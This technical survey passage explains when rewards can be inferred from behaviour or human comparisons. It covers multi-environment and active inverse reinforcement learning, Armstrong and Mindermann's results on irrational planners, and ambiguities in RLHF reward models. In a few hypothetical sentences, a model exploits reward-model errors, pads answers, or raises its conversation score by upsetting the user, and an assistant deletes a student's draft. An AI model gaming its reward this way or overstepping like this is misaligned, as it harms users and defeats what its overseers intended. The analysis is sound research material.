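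The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but the opposite of the true reward (−1 in state 1) fits the first policy perfectly and the second almost perfectly. If β = 0.01, an agent with the true reward takes the special action 49.8% of the time, and one with the opposite reward takes it 50.2% of the time. It would take about 50,000 choices for these frequencies to differ by two standard errors. Mistaking one reward for the other becomes a serious error in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave state 1. The agent leaves 34% of the time with the true reward and 64% with the opposite reward.

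Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of distance. The changes to the reward that leave behaviour in one environment unchanged form a linear space, and *principal angles* measure how much the directions of two such spaces differ. Constant rewards belong to both spaces, so one angle is always zero. If another direction in one space lies at a small angle to the other space, changing the reward along it barely affects behaviour in either environment. If all the remaining angles are large enough, a reward that nearly fits the agents' behaviour in both environments is nearly right in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

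They also prove that a reward learned in one environment transfers to others that differ only slightly from it. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Skalse and colleagues that even a tiny change can do large harm, because here the rewards are bounded and depend only on the state and action.

### Choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations are often hard to collect. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed set of environments and request demonstrations one round at a time.

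The method starts with a warm-up in which the learner goes through the environments in turn, because it doesn't yet know enough about the reward to tell which ones are informative. After that, it estimates how strongly the agent's behaviour in each environment would respond to each possible change in the reward. It then picks the environment where behaviour would respond most to the changes it has learned least about.

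Villin and colleagues measure success by the *worst-case loss*. For each environment, they find the best policy for the learned reward and calculate how far it falls short of optimal under the agent's true reward. The worst-case loss is the largest of these shortfalls. After the warm-up, it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments to choose from affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For environments outside the set, the loss includes a further error from any aspect of the reward that no environment in the set reveals. Neither more demonstrations nor a better choice among the environments in the set can reduce this error. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent's noisiness is known.

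In one experiment, the learner could choose from 100 mazes with 49 positions each. When it chose actively from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that going through the mazes in turn reached with 100. The guarantee doesn't cover this version, which skips the warm-up. The full two-phase method caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations. Active choice made little difference when the environments were randomly generated and all differed from one another to a similar degree. After 100 demonstrations, the loss in 1,000 new environments was 0.029 for the two-phase method and 0.032 for going through the environments in turn. When some environments were much more distinctive than others, the losses were 0.136 and 0.196.

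The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An agent that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the other squares. These mazes work like the "move" action that no longer leaves A, since both remove the prospect of a future reward, so the agent's behavior reveals the immediate ones.

### Transfer from a single environment

Two other papers from 2026 transfer rewards without varying the source environment, so they must choose among equivalent rewards in another way. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. In its experiment with a sepsis treatment simulator, the reference policy is to give no treatment.

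Such a convention amounts to a factual claim about the new environment. In the two-state example, an investigator might set the reward for staying to zero in both states, which implies v(B) − v(A) = −2.77. The resulting reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and predicts that the agent will choose "move" 94% of the time in the new environment. A reward that depends only on the state fits just as well but predicts 50%.

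Hao and colleagues improve the estimation that follows. The usual method learns the reward first and then plans with it, so errors in fitting the source data carry over into the plan. Their method solves both problems jointly, which removes the leading effect of these errors. With 2,500 source episodes, it cut the mean squared error in the estimated action values from 5.4 to 3.2, but the policy's shortfall from the optimum hardly changed, going from 0.171 to 0.168.

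Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe many agents with different rewards in the same environment, such as commuters on one rail network. They assume that a few shared patterns, weighted differently for each agent, account for everyone's choices. Data from commuters who have visited a station can then help infer the reward of a commuter who hasn't. This fills gaps in the data, but even an agent's complete policy would fit many rewards. Tran and colleagues choose among these rewards with the same kind of normalization as Hao and colleagues. Observing one agent in several environments, such as a commuter before and after a line closes, does more to resolve this ambiguity than observing many agents in one environment.

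### Does one reward persist?

Combining environments makes sense only if the same reward applies in all of them, and the data can refute this assumption. Under the condition in Cao and colleagues' theorem, a reward consistent with both policies either doesn't exist or is unique up to a constant. In the altered two-state world, an agent that chooses "move" in A 60% of the time should stay in B 88% of the time. If it stays only 67% of the time, no single reward explains its behaviour. Larger problems give stricter tests, because with n states and k actions the two policies must satisfy n(k − 2) + 1 such restrictions, or 31 for 10 states and 5 actions.

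But passing the test does not establish the assumption. An agent that hasn't noticed that "move" stopped working will go on choosing it 80% of the time and staying in B 80% of the time. The reward with v(B) = 0 predicts these same frequencies, so the investigator would accept that reward whatever the agent wants.

The reward may also depend on the outcome rather than the action. For example, an applicant gets a signing bonus only if they get the job, so an application that can't succeed doesn't earn it. If rewards depend on the current and next states, then under all three reward functions the agent will choose "move" 50% of the time in the altered world and stay in B 90% of the time. An investigator who assumes that rewards depend on actions will infer from the 50% that v(B) − v(A) = 2.77 and conclude that the agent enjoys being in B, even if it hates the work and wants only the bonus. That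 conclusion also predicts the 90%, so the test doesn't reveal the mistake.

Further changes to the transitions would not reveal the mistake, because the three reward functions differ only by potential shaping when rewards depend on the next state. The investigator would correctly predict the agent's behaviour after every such change but still be wrong about whether the agent benefits from being put in B. Changing the discount factor would distinguish the three reward functions.

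The experiments described here provide little evidence about whether real agents keep the same reward across environments, because Amin and Singh, Villin and colleagues, and Hao and colleagues studied simulated agents with one reward built in. Rolland and colleagues note that empirical work in economics often rejects simple reward functions for people and finds behavioural biases. Amin and colleagues split the reward into lasting concerns, θ, and task rewards, R. Only θ has to stay the same, but the learner must know R exactly. Both Villin and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the agents are slightly suboptimal for the assumed common reward, their guarantees still hold with a correspondingly larger error. But when the test fails badly, the learner can't tell from it whether the change was in the agent's reward, patience, noisiness or understanding of the new environment.

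## Human values when the person's rationality is also unknown

To infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, an investigator needs to know the agent's planner, which maps its reward function to its policy. Nobody knows a human's planner, and it isn't just a rational planner with noise added, because people make systematic errors such as underestimating how long their work will take and giving in to temptations they had planned to resist. An investigator who wants to learn what someone values must therefore infer both the reward function and the planner from a single policy.

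In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each state a reward between −1 and 1. The planner p contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The pair is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They too assume the investigator knows π perfectly.

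### Every reward function fits every policy

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One example is the planner that maps every reward function to π.

Excluding planners that ignore the reward, as this one does, would not remove the ambiguity. A planner could be perfectly rational for every reward function except R, and map R alone to π. The person has only one reward function, so their behaviour never shows what the planner would do with another.

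Suppose someone takes the cake every time it is on offer. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, and for this one they are:

| Planner | Reward for taking the cake | Reward for leaving it | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does π whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | The person doesn't care about cake |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | The person wants cake |
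| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | The person hates cake and always does what they like least |

For any policy π, let R_π give a reward of 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. The greedy planner picks π's action because it has the highest reward. Under −R_π, the same action has the lowest reward, so the anti-greedy planner picks it too.

A fourth possible explanation is that the person gets a reward of 0.3 from eating the cake and −0.9 from a stomach ache the next morning, but considers only the immediate reward. The planner is greedy here too, but someone who wanted to help would now take the cake away instead of serving more.

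### How badly a helper could do

The *regret* of a policy is the difference between its expected total reward and that of the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so observing the person can't rule out that reward function.

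The proof is short. Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs when the reward function is R and the helper follows the worst policy, π⁻, instead of the best, π⁺. If V(π) is the expected total of a policy π under R, then V(π⁺) − V(π⁻) = M. Reversing the sign of every reward makes π⁻ the best policy. The helper's policy π therefore has these two regrets:

under R: V(π⁺) − V(π)

under −R: V(π) − V(π⁻).

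They add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

In a single choice about cake, the largest possible regret is 2, the difference between rewards of 1 and −1. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no other rule has a better worst case.

The theorem doesn't show that large regret is likely. A helper with good reason to think some reward functions are more probable than others could do much better on average. But the helper can learn those probabilities from behaviour only if it already has probabilities for the planners, because the chance of seeing π under a given R depends on how the person plans.

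### Why simplicity does not settle it

Treating simpler hypotheses as more probable usually gets around theorems like this one, which assume nothing about the hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't do so here. They measure an object's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

A program that describes a compatible pair (p, R) needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to produce π. So no compatible pair can have a much shorter description than π. A program for π needs only a few extra instructions to describe a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, these instructions are "ignore the reward and do π" and "the reward is always 0". The descriptions of degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as those of any compatible pair can be.

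A similar argument applies to reversed rewards. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is. Changing two signs takes few instructions, and changing them again restores the original pair, so the two have nearly the same length. Even an investigator who had found the right pair could not defend it on grounds of simplicity against the hypothesis that the person wants exactly the opposite and plans exactly backwards.

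Armstrong and Mindermann prove these conclusions for any programming language in which the conversions add at most c bits. Each degenerate pair is then at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, and the lengths of (−p, −R) and (p, R) differ by at most c bits. They argue informally that c is small in ordinary languages, where finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

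They also conjecture, but do not prove, that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about which choices are rational, so a reasonable pair contains judgements that π does not determine.

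The argument against simplicity holds even if this conjecture is false. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy computes it from their real planner and reward. The indifferent pair's description can include that same program to specify π, so it is at most c bits longer. The two pairs would then be nearly tied on simplicity, instead of the degenerate pair being favoured. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a difference of ten bits is still a factor of about 1,000, but differences that small depend on the choice of programming language.

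The choice of language can reverse the result. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but the translator can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair has an extremely long description, though the designer would already have to know which pair is reasonable. It is an open problem which languages count as reasonable, so the result depends on a judgement.

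Other measures of complexity don't help much. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as π. Limiting only the reward's complexity also allows the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

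### Why more environments do not help

Changing the environment can help distinguish between reward functions if the investigator knows the planner and the planner stays the same. If the planner is unknown, the theorem applies to any number of environments, because π can include what the person does in all of them. For example, if the person pays €5 for cake but refuses to pay €10, π includes both choices, and every reward function still fits them with some planner.

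Requiring the planner to work the same way everywhere excludes planners invented for a single case. But Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that it doesn't exclude a planner that always minimizes reward. If cake is worth €7 to a rational person, they will buy it at €5 but not at €10. Suppose a second person dislikes cake as much as the first likes it, enjoys losing money and always chooses the worst option. Buying at €5 gives this person −7 + 5 = −2, which is worse than nothing, so they buy. At €10 it gives +3, so they refuse. The two people make the same choice at every price, so an investigator can't tell them apart by what they buy.

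### Assumptions that choose among the pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for premises about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They compare the need for such premises to David Hume's argument that what ought to be can't be derived from what is. They also argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational.

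One candidate assumption is that people are *nearly rational*. This rules out the cake hater who plans backwards, but it doesn't rule out R_π. A perfectly rational agent with that reward function would follow π, because π earns the maximum reward at every step. The assumption therefore also needs some restriction on rewards, and even then it will give the wrong values for a person who takes the cake every time and is worse off for it.

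Shah and colleagues tested near-rationality against another assumption, that the investigator knows what the person wants in some tasks and can learn the planner from those. They simulated twelve kinds of agent on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalizing squares. There was a rational agent and five biased ones, which were short-sighted, tempted by small rewards nearby, inclined to take long detours to avoid such temptation, or over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network played the part of the planner, and rewards could depend only on the square. The researchers planned optimally with each inferred reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

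| Treatment of the planner | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last version inferred almost useless rewards, yet it predicted the agents' actions best. For the rational agent, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. These predictions were for new grids with the walls rearranged, so predicting well in unfamiliar environments didn't show that the inferred reward was right. Starting from an optimal planner makes the training more likely to find a pair in which the agent pursues its reward instead of avoiding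 it, but the same pairs still fit the data.

The learned planner lost some reward because its network only approximates planning. For the rational agent, an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, which is true for the six agents without noise. But the exact planner earned only 8.7% for the noisily rational agent, and over all twelve agents it averaged 71.9%, compared with 89.5% for the learned planner.

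All these agents were simulated and used the same planner in every task. Shah and colleagues consider a single planner a strong assumption for people, who probably have different biases in different tasks. An experimenter can offer people money and measure how impatient they are, but someone may be patient with money and impulsive with cake. Even treating the reward as "known" assumes that the participants want the money and not, say, to finish early.

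### Modelling particular biases

An investigator can also build a specific bias into the planner. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. A model that includes people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take can explain this without assuming that the student wanted to miss the deadline. A model that instead attributes the behaviour to an excessive preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

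Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one if the irrationality is modelled correctly. Suppose we know that someone makes sensible plans but gives in to any cake that tempts them enough. If they set out to buy a salad and come back with cake, we learn that cake is tempting to them but not worth having. A rational person's trip would show only which of the two they prefer. But in Chan and colleagues' experiments, treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior estimate of the reward.

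This benefit depends on having the right model of the bias, and behaviour alone can't show which model is right. Psychological experiments provide evidence about biases, but researchers interpret that evidence using assumptions about what the participants want.

### Speech and the inside of the head

Asking the person does not resolve the ambiguity, because speaking is also an action, so it is part of π and the theorem applies to it. If the cake eater says "I wish I could stop", that seems to favour the stomach-ache explanation, but someone who simply wants cake and says what others expect to hear would use the same words.

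Speech becomes informative if we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want. Most of us rely on this assumption daily, and it is often reasonable, but it is also normative. It requires people to have stable views to report, too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their values. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after an experimenter argued for one of them.

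Evidence about how a person reaches a decision adds information that their policy doesn't contain. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he is ahead. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could check whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and whether she calls when she thinks those chances are high or low.

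This works only if we know what the quantities in the procedure stand for. A programmer may have named a variable "probability of winning", but the brain has no such labels, so someone has to work out which neural activity represents that estimate.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so the damage a small error does matters. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that assumes a person uses planner f when the person uses planner g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function R_H satisfying f(R_H) = g(R), where R is the true reward function. They call f robust to this error if R_H is always equivalent to R for the purpose at hand, for instance by having the same optimal policies.

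An online summary of the work, also titled *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists the errors that the standard planners tolerate. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gives the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if its mistakes don't follow the assumed exponential pattern. If the only error is in the noise parameter β, the learner also ranks all policies correctly. The assumption of perfect optimality is not robust to errors like these.

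Many human biases fall outside this safe range because they make people choose the worse action more often than the better one. If the cake eater takes the cake 90% of the time but would be better off leaving it, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that they should take it.

Any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can be harmful. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a traveller can go directly to a destination for a reward of 5, or go through a village, with a reward of 0 for each leg. The traveller's discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.91. The learner may infer rewards of 5 for the direct route, 910 for reaching the village and −1,000 for the second leg. With the assumed discount factor, the village route is worth 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so these rewards perfectly fit the traveller's choice of the direct route. With the traveller's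 real discount factor, the village route is worth 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10, so the learned rewards wrongly rank it above the direct route.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) generalizes this with a measure of distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. For all the standard planners, any error in the assumed discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, provided that actions affect the next state. The same is true of errors in the assumed transition probabilities. This matters for human biases because someone who underestimates how long a paper will take is planning with the wrong transition probabilities.

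These are worst-case results. The traveller example, like the earlier bus example, needs enormous rewards that nearly cancel, so limiting the size of rewards would greatly reduce the damage. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward, but the proof uses reward functions close to zero. With β = 1, a person who gains 0.001 from taking the cake takes it 50.025% of the time, and one who loses 0.001 takes it 49.975% of the time. Confusing these opposite rewards hardly matters, because both are so small.

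*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that we should probably give up on IRL if small errors in the model of behaviour can cause large errors in the reward. Simulations by Shah and colleagues suggest that the damage from such errors varies greatly. Assuming optimality yielded 87.5% of the maximum reward with the overconfident agent, but only 7.0% with its noisy version.

### Radical interpretation

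The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar problem in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour. If they say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Quine argued that incompatible translations of the whole language could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say.

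Donald Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) treats belief and meaning together, because the sentences a person accepts depend on both. He proposed a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. He thought that interpreting anyone at all requires this assumption. On this view, we have no grounds for saying that someone hates cake if everything they do leads to more cake.

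In a 1974 paper with the same title, David Lewis added desire to the problem, asking how all the physical facts about a person, Karl, determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Belief and desire can compensate for each other in explaining an action, as in Alice's poker game. Lewis required Karl's actions to serve his desires according to his beliefs, which restricts the planner. He also required Karl to have mostly the beliefs and desires that someone with his life history ought to have, which restricts the reward as well.

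Quine held that when several translations pass every test, there is no fact about which is correct. Lewis replied that if two very different interpretations satisfied all the known constraints, this would only prove that we had not yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are compatible with both positions because they concern what follows from a policy and a preference for simplicity. Lewis allowed the interpreter every physical fact about Karl, the person being interpreted, including the state of his brain.

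## Reward models trained on human comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they read a prompt and two answers and choose the better answer. Developers train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, so that its scores predict these choices. They then train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

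Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a person who asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer, but we can't tell from this choice alone whether they valued the name, the caveat or the extra length.

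### A free constant for each prompt

Suppose a person's liking for answer y to prompt x is r(x, y) plus random noise, drawn independently for each answer from a Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such noise terms has a logistic distribution, so the person prefers y to y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If y₊ is the preferred answer in each comparison and y₋ the rejected one, the log-likelihood of a dataset is

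Σ log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

and training looks for the scores that maximize it. Adding any number c(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x leaves every difference unchanged, because c(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that people will choose the first answer 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101.

This is a case of potential shaping. If the prompt is the starting state and the process ends after the answer, shaping adds −Φ(x) to the reward for every answer, so c(x) = −Φ(x).

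The constant usually makes no difference to the language model's training. Developers try to keep the model close to a *reference policy* π_ref, typically the model as it was before this stage, so that it doesn't exploit errors in the reward model. For each prompt they maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the *KL divergence* is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers drawn from π. The solution is

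π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is greatest when π = π*. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/λ), so π* stays the same.

The constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts. A developer might look for the questions a model answers worst, or pass a question to a human whenever the best answer scores below zero. The results would depend on c(x), which the human comparisons do not determine. Comparing two models by their average scores is safe only if both answer the same prompts.

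Long conversations are also a problem. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent, but in a conversation each reply affects the next prompt. If c(x) happens to be 3 points higher when the user is upset, a model trained to maximize its total score over the conversation could raise that score by upsetting the user.

### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, introduced a method (DPO) that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for r gives

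r(x, y) = λ log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. That model then predicts people's choices from the language model's own probabilities, which DPO adjusts to fit the data.

By the same equation, two reward functions with the same optimal policy can differ only in λ log Z(x), which is constant for each prompt. As shown above, adding such a constant never changes the policy. So for a given λ and a reference policy that gives every answer some probability, two reward functions predict the same comparisons exactly when they have the same optimal policy.

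DPO implicitly selects the reward function with Z(x) = 1 from each class. If λ = 1 and the reference policy gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5, scores of 2 and 1 lead to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. DPO's implied scores are then log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62, which still differ by 1. But this convention sets the same baseline for every prompt, whether the reference policy's answers to it are good or bad, so DPO's implied scores are no better for comparing prompts.

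This match also requires comparisons that link all the answers. If people compare answer A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, adding 5 to the scores of both A and B fits the data equally well but changes the policy. Real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so a reward model has to generalize from features that answers to different prompts share.

### Comparing trajectories

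People can also compare *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions that a robot or game-playing agent goes through. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to each trajectory's total discounted reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between trajectory fragments of all lengths determine the reward of every possible transition. For example, comparing a single step with an empty fragment measures that step's reward directly.

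If people compare only complete trajectories, their comparisons determine the reward only up to potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential k. They also leave the rewards of unreachable transitions unconstrained. The shaping adds −k to every trajectory's total reward, so it cancels in every comparison. If both trajectories in each comparison also start in the same state, like two answers to one prompt, different starting states can have different potentials.

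Comparisons can reveal preferences that behaviour doesn't. The commuter's choice between bus and bicycle couldn't show whether they preferred punctual or late buses, but asking them to compare a punctual ride with a late one would.

As with behaviour, comparisons reveal more about what people value when people sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a punctual bus ride is worth 10 to the commuter, a late one 0 and the bicycle either 4 or 6. Error-free comparisons rank the bicycle between the two bus rides in both cases. But if the bus is late half the time, its average value is 5, so the commuter should take the bus if the bicycle is worth 4 and the bicycle if it is worth 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the commuter would choose the bicycle over a late bus 98.2% of the time in the first case and 99.8% in the second, so enough repeated comparisons would distinguish the two.

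Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. A safer way to get the same information is to ask people to compare lotteries, such as the bicycle against an even chance of a punctual bus or a late one.

### Features that always occur together

A reward model can also be ambiguous in a way that affects which answer it prefers. Suppose the reward is

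r = w₁q + w₂l,

where q is an answer's quality and l its length, both on a scale from 0 to 5. If q = l for every answer in the data, the difference between two scores is (w₁ + w₂)(q − q′). Suppose that when one answer is a point higher on both scales, people choose it 88% of the time. Then w₁ + w₂ = 2, but nothing in the data fixes either weight.

Now take a good short answer with q = 4 and l = 1, and a mediocre padded one with q = 2 and l = 5:

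| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Score of short answer | Score of padded answer | Predicted share choosing the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 98% |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 7 | 12% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 10 | 0.03% |

All three reward models fit the original comparisons perfectly. A language model trained with the second or third will learn to pad its answers, even if the people who made the comparisons cared only about quality. Choosing the reward model with the smallest sum of squared weights doesn't prevent this, because that model has weights (1, 1).

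Adding comparisons between equally good answers of different lengths would resolve the ambiguity. If one answer is a point longer, people will choose it with probability σ(w₂), which is 50% for w₂ = 0, 73% for w₂ = 1 and 88% for w₂ = 2.

In real data, quality and length are rarely perfectly correlated, so the weights are usually identifiable but may be hard to estimate. Suppose the differences in q and l have equal variance and correlation ρ, and most choice probabilities are close to 1/2. Estimating w₁ − w₂ as precisely as w₁ + w₂ then takes (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as many comparisons, which is 4 times as many for ρ = 0.6 and 19 times as many for ρ = 0.9.

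### What causal conclusions require

Predicting how people would react if an answer were shorter but no worse is a causal problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out assumptions under which comparisons can be used to make such predictions. The recorded choice must be the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those answers. No unobserved factor may influence both which texts people see and what they prefer. Every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing in the data.

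The last assumption is unrealistic, because most texts never appear in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions, that a limited set of features fully determines the reward and that every combination of those features is possible. If q always equals l, the data contain no good short answers, which violates the second assumption. The two assumptions are sufficient for the reward to be identifiable, but not necessary.

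To measure the effect of correlated features, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. They simulated choices by a person who gives truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following ¾, and hid the ratings from the reward model. Then they varied the correlation between the two features in the training data:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
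|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on data like the training data falls by less than two points, so a developer who tested only on such data would hardly notice the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is a realistic case. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the features never agree perfectly in this experiment, so unlimited data would still identify the reward.

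The assumption about unobserved factors often fails because the people who judge the answers also write the prompts. For example, doctors may ask more specialized medical questions than other users and also have a stronger preference for technical answers. A reward model could then learn that everyone who asks such questions wants technical answers.

A second experiment used comparisons in which some people judged how helpful answers to ordinary requests were, and others judged how harmless answers to provocative requests were. The reward model was given each person's objective and had to predict choices for the opposite kind of request. When objective and type of request always matched in training, all three network designs scored just under 55% on this test. Adding some mismatched examples improved all three, and the best was then the design trained to keep its internal features from revealing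 the person's objective.

### Using several environments

Data from different sources can separate features without specially designed pairs. Suppose that better answers are longer on one website, with l = q, and shorter on another, with l = 5 − q. Comparisons from the first site determine w₁ + w₂, and those from the second determine w₁ − w₂. If both equal 2, then w₂ = 0 and people care only about quality. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a general method based on this idea, *invariant risk minimization*, which looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The method works only if the misleading correlations vary between environments while the relevant relationships stay the same.

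Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, prove a related result for reward models. They divide the features of an answer into those that affect the reward and spurious ones that don't, and assume that environments differ only in the spurious ones. The model learns a *representation*, a list of numbers that summarizes the answer. Under three conditions, this representation contains exactly the reward-relevant features, up to an invertible relabelling:

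- The environments vary enough that any event which depends on the spurious features has different probabilities in at least two of them.
- The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- The representation contains everything needed to predict the reward, and the true reward-relevant features contain nothing superfluous.

The proof is by contradiction. If the representation depended on length, for example, some set of its values would correspond to an event that depends on length. By the first condition, that event would have different probabilities in two environments, which contradicts the second condition. So the representation depends only on reward-relevant features. If it encoded two different values of these features identically and could still predict the reward, the distinction between them would be superfluous, which contradicts the third condition.

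The assumption that environments differ only in spurious features is restrictive. If one website has better answers than another, their distributions of quality differ too, and no representation that captures quality can satisfy the second condition.

Yang and colleagues' training method, CausalRM, also doesn't use separate environments; they leave that to future work. It splits the representation into two parts, predicts the reward from one and trains the other to be useless for predicting it. If quality and length agreed perfectly, they would predict the reward equally well, and the method would have no basis for separating them.

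CausalRM can still help when a spurious feature agrees only imperfectly with the preference labels. In one test, researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, so in about 4% of pairs only the rejected answer had the phrase. On test data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, a standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7 points.

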